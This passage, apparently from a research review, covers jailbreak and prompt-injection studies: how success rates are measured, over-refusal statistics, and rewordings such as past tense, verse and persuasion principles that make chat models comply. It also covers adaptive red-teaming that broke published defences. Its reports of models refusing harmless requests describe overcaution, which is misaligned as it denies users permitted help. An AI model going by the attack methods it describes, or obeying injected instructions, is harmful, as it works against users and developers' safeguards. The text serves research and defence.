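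Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary level of randomness. When Llama 2-7B answered each of their 50 unmodified requests once, none of the three evaluators found a success. When it answered each request 100 times, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the usefulness evaluator. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition alone seems to have produced some real failures of safety training, although keyword matching made them look about twice as common as they were.

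The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional-scenario attack scored 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenarios rose to 66%. But they also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. The response limit may therefore not explain the whole reversal.

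*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing only the number of attempts can change which attack does better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request did worse than machine-written suffixes on the first attempt but had overtaken them by the 15th.

### Averages and dependent attempts

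The repetition formula applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success, and it can go badly wrong when applied to an average. These three sets of 100 requests all have an average success rate of 2% on the first attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected requests broken after 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 87 |
| 4% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 49 |
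| 100% for two requests, 0% for the rest | 2 |

Real requests also vary in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the failure rate for a single request falls exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over many requests often falls more slowly, following a power law, because the requests that still fail are increasingly the hard ones.

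Feng and colleagues used this variation to predict success rates for large numbers of attempts. In their model, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by roughly the same factor. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the factor is 0.4, then 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the repetition formula to each request's observed rate gave an error of 12.0 points, partly because that method predicts that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never be broken. The predicted rates are those a judge would report, so they include any false alarms.

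Attempts on the same request are often not independent. A model set to little or no randomness, for example, may give nearly the same response every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which 100 attempts used identical text and a fixed random seed, so only small irregularities in the computation could make the responses differ. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced. If 100 attempts produce only five distinct responses, a 2% chance of success per attempt gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, not the 87% expected from 100 independent attempts.

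Some wordings may be much more likely to work than others, in which case repeating one wording adds less information than trying new ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) therefore counts wordings separately from the responses to each.

Attempts in the same chat affect each other. Willison found that an early refusal made later persuasion harder. People also learn from failed attempts, which can make the next one more likely to succeed. On commercial services they may be suspended before they reach 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. A real attacker could therefore do better or worse than the formula predicts.

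### One method or the best of many

A universal jailbreak has to work across a set of forbidden requests, but many reported success rates allow a different jailbreak for each request. Wei and colleagues, for example, succeeded on every request by choosing among many attacks, which doesn't show that any one of them was universal. In the StrongREJECT tests on GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on average, while choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.95.

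The same difference appears between versions of a single attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two attacks on 100 requests. They tried nine configurations of an attack in which a second model refines the prompt over several rounds, and 36 of an attack that encodes the request.

| Attack and target model | Average configuration | Best configuration | At least one configuration |
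|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Refinement, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best single configuration's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than that of all the configurations combined. A developer who defended only against that one would leave the model vulnerable on many requests. The best configuration also overstates typical performance. With the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, its success rate was about five times the average.

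Some of the gap may come from repetition, because a request tried in 36 configurations has 36 chances to succeed or trigger a false alarm. Maple and colleagues did not compare the combined figures with those from repeating the best configuration 36 times, so their results don't show how much the variety added. The models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

Another bias arises when a researcher tries many configurations on a set of requests and reports the best one's score on the same set, because part of that score is luck. Testing that configuration on new requests would remove the bias.

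### What a reported rate must state

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both recommend much fuller reporting. For a reader to compare one attack success rate with another, each report needs to state:

- what counts as success, including any score threshold, and which requests the researchers used;
- who or what judged the responses, and how often that judge was wrong on this attack and this model;
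- whether the rate counts attempts or requests;
- how many attempts each request received, when they stopped, and how often the unmodified request succeeded with the same number;
- whether one method had to work on every request, and how many versions the researchers tried before choosing it;
- the model version, its settings and any filters around it;
- how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the whole experiment.

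## Controlled tests of when chat models refuse

In controlled tests, rewording a request without changing its meaning often changes whether a chat model refuses it, so refusals do not depend only on what a request means. Models also refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two senses, as in asking where to buy a can of coke. Others use violent figures of speech, ask about violence in a video game, or ask what an alarming word means. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful counterparts with as few changes as possible, so that "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person". These help identify models that answer everything. One Mistral model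 fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it also complied with the most dangerous requests.

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without Meta's original standing safety instructions, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

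Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. This explains the can of coke example well, but it is a less complete explanation for questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of those 25 questions, apparently despite detecting the setting, which most of its responses mentioned.

### False refusals in 2026

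Current models rarely make these mistakes on XSTest, but they still make them on harder tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused.

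| Test | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 6.2% | 19.3% | 9.9% | 32.8% | 7.0% | 25.9% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 15.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 45.2% | 15.2% | 36.7% |
| PHTest (harmless) | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| PHTest (controversial) | 3.0% | 8.4% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
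| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 80.8% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 97.8% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar questions. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject were designed to provoke false refusals, so false refusal rates on them are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

It seems a model can be good at refusing harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 refused the most in both categories, but Gemini 3 Flash refused nearly as many of the harmful requests and only a third as many of the harmless FalseReject prompts.

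The table covers only refusals that the models wrote themselves. Anthropic also runs a guard classifier in front of Opus 5, which blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate on that test in the table, but including these blocks raises its rate to 23.6%. Across all the prompts, the classifier blocked 794 and the model refused 790. Retraining Opus 5 to reduce false refusals would therefore address only about half of its refusals.

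Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models identical biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these and 51.9% of the borderline ones, whereas a model that judged risk accurately would refuse the borderline ones more often. Models that act on a user's behalf can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether such models proceed with an action or hold back, and found that they wrongly held back in 28.1% of cases and wrongly proceeded in 1.0%.

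### Separating the refusal from the reason

The way developers write refusals in their training data may cause some false refusals. A typical training refusal opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the apology, which they call the refusal statement, from the explanation.

The researchers fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. The harmful requests were the same in every version, but the responses contained the statement, the reason or both. In another version, the reason named the requested action and what was wrong with it. The table shows how often two of the models then answered XSTest's harmless questions and the harmful requests in a test called MaliciousInstruct.

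| Safety responses used in training | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the action | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the statement made both models answer many more harmless questions. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is mostly fair. The reason-only versions answered a few more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, but their average harmful compliance across four tests that include jailbreaks was about the same as that of the versions with both parts (20% against 21% for Llama, and 15% against 16% for Mistral).

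Further experiments suggest that a fixed opening is the main problem, whatever it says. When the researchers moved the refusal statement to the end of each response, Llama answered 60% of the harmless questions instead of 39%. When they kept only the reasons but began every safety response with "Thank you for asking!", it answered 44%, little better than with an apology. With 15 different refusal statements, it answered 55%. A fixed opening is probably easy to learn in training, since the model can produce the same few words whenever a prompt looks alarming. This fits the evidence that refusal training mostly changes the start of a response.

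Kim and Kim also tested whether models learn to associate a refusal statement with particular words. They chose five words, including "shoot" and "steal", and trained five versions of Llama on the same 256 harmful requests. Each version was assigned a different word, and only the responses to requests containing that word, about 51 of them, began with a refusal statement. The "shoot" version answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% for the reason-only model. Its results for the other words hardly changed, except for "money".

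The "money" result is less clear because compliance on those questions fell from 60% to 36% in the version that targeted the word, but also fell to 42% in all four other versions. Each word had only 50 test questions, so some of the smaller drops amount to three or five questions. The experiment is still good evidence of a shortcut, because the harmful requests were identical and only the placement of the stock phrase differed.

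These models were small, and their training included a few hundred safety examples and no preference training. Even the best of them answered fewer of XSTest's harmless questions than the released models Jordan tested. The study therefore identifies one way false refusals can arise, but it doesn't show how many of today's false refusals arise this way.

### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

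Whether a chat model refuses a harmful request also depends on how the request is worded. For *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a model to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% of the rewritten ones on a single attempt, and 88% within 20 attempts. The last figure was 65% when a stricter judge model was used.

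OpenAI's early reasoning models did no better, with attack success rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview with 20 attempts. But many of their answers were generic or left out details, so the judge probably overstated how useful they would be to an attacker.

The researchers easily closed this gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of harmless borderline requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack succeeded on 24% of new requests and the model refused 6% of harmless borderline requests. More varied training data might improve the trade-off.

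Newer models seem to have learned to refuse some of these disguises without learning to refuse disguised requests in general. Hajizadeh (2026), in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, found that two small GPT-5 models refused all 50 requests in an unfamiliar framing that had worked 52% to 58% of the time on GPT-4o models. After a further variation, the GPT-5 models complied with about half. Hajizadeh acknowledges that this last figure may be inflated, because the test used material from GPT-4o that was closer to compliance than anything the newer models would have produced themselves. Putting harmful requests into verse also weakened refusal in every model family tested, according to *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025).

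Researchers looking for jailbreaks tend to report the changes that work, which could make wording seem to matter more than it usually does. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, avoided this by choosing the rewordings in advance. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in its usual form and four others, including a paraphrase and a translation, and sent every version to five older models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

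On average, the rewording made little difference. Only one of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the usual one showed a significant increase in harmful answers, and five showed a decrease. But responses to individual requests changed in both directions, and these changes cancelled out in the averages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests handled safely in the usual form drew a harmful answer in at least one other form.

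Testing five forms of a request gives a model more chances to fail than testing one, so some of these changes could have been random. To check, the researchers sent the usual form five times to two of the models, with the randomness setting at zero. None of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one. They also reworded XSTest's harmless questions and found that 6% to 18% of them went from an answer to a refusal. Rewording therefore seems to cause both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and a test that uses one wording per request will miss many of these errors.

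### Ordinary persuasion

A user can also keep the request unchanged and add a social reason to comply. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described seven principles of persuasion, such as deferring to authority and acting consistently with earlier commitments. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested in *Call Me A Jerk* whether these principles work on GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, they asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that lacked the principle. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

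*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of the study, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. It tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on. The researchers dropped the insult request and asked about six regulated substances, chosen because the models neither always refused nor always complied. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. Using the persuasion principles raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

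| Principle | Insult, 2025: without | Insult, 2025: with | Drugs, 2026: without | Drugs, 2026: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

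The 2026 publication shows that the effect extends beyond one old model. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Reasoning did not prevent the effect, although the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them.

The overall effect was 16 percentage points, down from 39. Meincke and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the insult was an easier request, but that can't explain much of the drop. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reports that persuasion had raised compliance with the drug request alone from 38.5% to 76.5%, about as much as for the insult. A more likely reason is that the newer models resist persuasion better, though the substances and the scoring also changed.

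In the 2026 study, compliance with the control prompts, which used no persuasion principle, ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same. The controls differed in setting and format because each had to match its persuasive counterpart. These incidental differences changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than any of the seven principles did. The researchers rightly warn against treating their results as a ranking of the principles.

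Jordan also points out that a response could count as compliant if it named ingredients without quantities, and that GPT-5 mini graded every response, including its own. The gap between each prompt and its control is therefore more informative than the absolute compliance rates, which don't show how often a model gave complete instructions.

Jordan's main experiment suggests that Meincke and colleagues are too broad in concluding that susceptibility to persuasion is a general property of language models. It tested a technique that works on people, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. The 60 smaller requests were for a critical opinion about a type of institution, so little was at stake. With the technique, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Opus 5 but fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On requests that the models had refused in public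 tests, the technique did not significantly increase compliance for any model.

### One weakness or many

If all jailbreaks exploited the same weakness, a developer could look for its trace inside the model and block every attack at once. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this idea with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. (The total fits if it includes the 300 unaltered requests.)

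Researchers ran the jailbreak attempts on five small open models and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it began to respond. They then trained detectors to predict from this state whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new attempts that used methods they had been trained on, the detectors were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

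The researchers then took each of the ten most successful methods in turn, left it out of the training data, and tested the detectors on it. Accuracy often fell below 50%, but the detectors worked consistently better on a Mistral model, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

The detectors may also have taken a shortcut. Some methods succeed much more often than others, so a detector could do well on familiar methods by recognising the method and predicting its usual result. It would then fail on a new method even if every jailbreak worked for the same underlying reason. Kirch and colleagues partly addressed this concern by using the detectors to adjust a model's internal state. This could make harmful compliance more or less common, which suggests that the detectors had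 found something that affects the model's behaviour. Either way, the findings suggest that a detector trained on old jailbreaks can't be relied on to catch new ones.

Attacks also transfer between models less reliably than early results suggested. Zou and colleagues had used automated search to find strings that worked on several chatbots. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the search and tested the strings, which they call triggers, on 13 open models. The triggers worked on some models but had almost no effect on the six that had preference training for safety. They often failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2. Searching directly on the larger one raised its rate of harmful responses by only four percentage points.

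Models fine-tuned only on example dialogues were far more vulnerable. They looked safe because they refused plain harmful requests, but the search found effective triggers for them faster. Most of those triggers also worked on new kinds of harmful requests.

Preference training may explain only part of the resistance, because the models came from different developers and several of the resistant ones had also gone through extensive red-teaming. Making models resistant may also have led them to refuse harmless requests. The Llama 2 family, among the most resistant, included the model that fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless questions.

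Readable changes seem to carry over between models better than triggers do. The past-tense rewriting worked to some degree on every model that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried, and persuasion raised compliance in models from three companies. This is probably because developers' safety data leave out many of the same forms of request. If so, developers would need to add examples for each gap separately, which fits the finding that the GPT-5 models' resistance to one framing did little to protect them from a variation on it.

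### Uncertainty about intent

A defender of the models could reply that many of these changes affect more than wording. People who ask how something happened in the past are more often students or historians than people who ask for instructions are, and a request that seems to come from an expert may more often have a legitimate purpose. Without direct information about the user, a model has to rely on such evidence, as a pharmacist or librarian would.

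All six models in Jordan's test refused PHTest's controversial prompts at least twice as often as its harmless ones, so their refusals do depend on how risky a request is. Rewriting requests in the future tense also worked less well than the past tense, at 61% compared with 88% on GPT-4o and 5% compared with 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If any unfamiliar phrasing were enough to avoid a refusal, the two tenses should have done about equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more benign, although the safety data may also have contained more future-tense or hypothetical requests.

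Jordan's strongest evidence comes from 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that the chat models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Another model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the chat models then answered 263 of them on every attempt. Jordan would have expected about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference. The topic alone evidently did not cause the refusals. The type of output requested seems to matter a great deal, but the rewriting also changed the words, and Jordan has yet to run a control that rephrases each request without changing what it asks for.

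Uncertainty about intent can't explain all the errors. The intent behind a question about where to buy a can of coke is fairly clear. A deadline or a compliment doesn't indicate whether a user means harm, yet both raised compliance in the persuasion experiments. In Kim and Kim's study, adding a polite opening to the training responses made the model refuse more harmless questions, even though the opening added no information about anyone's intent.

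Zhou and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because a judge model checked whether each rewording preserved the original intent, and excluding those that failed hardly changed the results. The requests whose verdicts changed may still have been borderline. With randomness off, a model refuses a request every time even if refusing is only slightly more likely than complying, and a small change in phrasing could then reverse the verdict.

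The number of borderline requests differs between models. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) counted 75 for GPT-5.2 and between 32 and 38 for each Claude model. It also found that GPT-5.2 behaved less consistently (75%, compared with 87% to 89% for the Claude models). When the Claude models were highly confident about whether they would refuse, they were almost always right. A model's decision on these high-confidence requests is probably too firm for small changes in wording to matter much, but the study did not test this by rewording them.

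A model can assess what its answer would make possible even when it has good reason to be unsure about the user. A question about history may deserve a historical answer, but working instructions are equally dangerous whatever the question's tense. In summaries of their reasoning, the o1 models sometimes identified a past-tense request as potentially harmful, then answered because it was about history, occasionally with more detail than the history required.

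## Skilled people attacking defended models

A fixed test set gives every model the same prompts, regardless of the model's defences. A person can read each response, guess which cue the defence relies on and change the next prompt accordingly. This kind of attack is called adaptive. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques in this way.

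### Half an hour for each request

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack four defences built on a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Most of the red-teamers had worked on at least three leading language models before their release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience of chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

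The testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set and classifier. Each tester had 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages, but had no access to the model's internals. Up to three testers tried each request, each starting from scratch. A success counted only if a human reviewer accepted it and GPT-4o then agreed.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
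|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 70.4% |

In the middle column, a request counts as broken if any of six automated single-message attacks succeeded. The RR and LAT results are the most informative because the same researchers ran both kinds of attack. CYGNET's 0% comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used different standing instructions. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

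DERTA's developers trained the model to refuse at any point in a response, but it did worst of the four defended models. This is evidence against shallow refusal as the main explanation for hand-written jailbreaks. The study has no results for Llama 3 without a defence, so DERTA may have helped a little, but deeper refusal was clearly not enough to stop the attacks.

In an optional survey, testers described how they found weaknesses. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so some testers asked plain questions to identify those words and then avoided them. One complained that even a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish, because the answer would mention disease. If these impressions are right, the defence relied partly on vocabulary, which led it to block harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Another tester, who had relied heavily on one approach against CYGNET,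 found that it hardly worked against LAT and switched to something else. A fixed test using only the first approach would have made LAT look secure.

About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message. The study didn't test people limited to one message or programs that could hold a conversation, so it can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from the advantage of a longer chat.

The testers also attacked a model that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. The testers had no background in the subject and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and ended the testing after 240 hours of work in total. On 43 questions, the testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, so some of the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

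Leading models have become much harder to break. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, recalls in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that clever red-teamers in the company's first public contest, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. Fredrikson, whose company tests models for both developers, considers their newer models substantially more robust. Automated attackers have improved too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that the most capable models already attacked about as well as experienced people, and that people often miss effective but unnatural inputs, such as suffixes found by automated search.

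### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

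Some of these defences protect against jailbreaks, but most are for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. It is an attack on the user by an outsider, unlike a jailbreak, which is usually an attempt by the user to get around the developer's restrictions.

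The defences fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markings to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are guard classifiers.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. On HarmBench, their attacks had a 98% success rate against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR and CYGNET. A year earlier, human testers had broken RR on only about half of their HarmBench requests. The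 automated attacks in that 2024 comparison had not adapted to the defence, which probably explains much of the gap between people and programs.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. An automated search against MELON on one model succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence and in 95% with a full description of it.

The next table covers the defences that the search attacked on AgentDojo with two commercial models. The fixed attack is a standard message supplied with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed with each defence in place.

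| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 61% |
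| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 66% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A new defence tested on that model with that attack would therefore get a perfect score without contributing to it.

Repetition accounts for part of the increase in success from fixed to adaptive attacks. The search could make up to 800 tries per scenario, and one success was enough. It usually needed far fewer, with a median of 14 tries when it beat Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

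Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on extra instructions make a model no more robust. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The difference could be partly due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs of the search. PIGuard gave the most consistent protection, but GPT-5 Mini completed only 54% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 72% without it. The 12 defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people attacked in a separate test.

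### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. The contestants attacked ten models and five of the defences without knowing whether a defence was present. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, and according to the paper they beat every challenge.

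The appendix lists a 0.0% success rate for attacks on GPT-5 in one travel task, with and without a filter, which seems to contradict this. Rounding or the scoring could explain the discrepancy. Contestants earned points only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction and still finished the user's task, but the paper's main figures count only whether it carried out the hidden instruction.

The contest's success rates are a poor measure of how well each defence worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest offered a $200 prize for the shortest working prompt on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. A few people doing this could raise the success rate in either condition.

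### Comparing people with programs

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because the search ran only once per scenario, while the human figure pools everyone who tried, possibly several hundred people per scenario. With that many people, at least one would probably succeed even if each had only a small chance.

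Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two people did worse than the search. So the contest is good evidence that a large group of people finds weaknesses that one run of an automated search misses, but not that a typical red-teamer does better than the search.

Averaging over all contestants would understate what skilled attackers can do, because most people who enter open contests aren't experts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a public platform with 30 challenges. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. Of the 1,674 users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

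Mulla and colleagues found that users succeeded more often when they automated at least some of their attempts (69.5%) than when they worked entirely by hand (47.6%). But users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the apparent benefit of automation may come from persistence. On some challenges, successful manual attacks took less time than successful automated ones.

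The comparison also depends on how effort is measured. A program can send hundreds of prompts while a person thinks about one, so counting prompts favours people, while counting hours favours programs. Li, Han and colleagues said human testing cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks they used, and warned that equal budgets might give different results.

By July 2026, a model trained to attack other models had far outperformed people in at least one setting. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this model, which improved by competing with defenders that were learning at the same time. In a replica of a Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The test covered only prompt injection, and OpenAI's announcement omits how many people took part and how many tries each side had. Even so, a gap this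 large makes it hard to argue that people are generally the stronger attackers.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of one class of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities. This is a real improvement against a strong attacker, but the model had trained against that attacker. The 12 defences had also looked good against familiar attacks, so testing should continue with people who might try something else. OpenAI is continuing its human red-teaming.

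### Public contests as evidence

Public contests have collected far more hand-written attacks than any laboratory study. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe an early contest with more than 2,800 participants and $37,500 in prizes. Contestants tried to make three models abandon a task, such as translation, and print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have had no solution.

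In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of prompts in the practice area worked, compared with 83.2% of the prompts that people entered for points. The models were the same, but most people tested their prompts before entering them. The scoring rules also influenced which model people attacked. A success against ChatGPT earned double points, and ChatGPT received nearly half the practice prompts, while GPT-3, the default choice, received a tenth.

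Gray Swan's contest to attack AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 models, 44 scenarios and a prize fund of $171,800. Contestants broke every model on every type of target behaviour, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Attacks succeeded in an average of 12.7% of sessions, each of which could include many attempts. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

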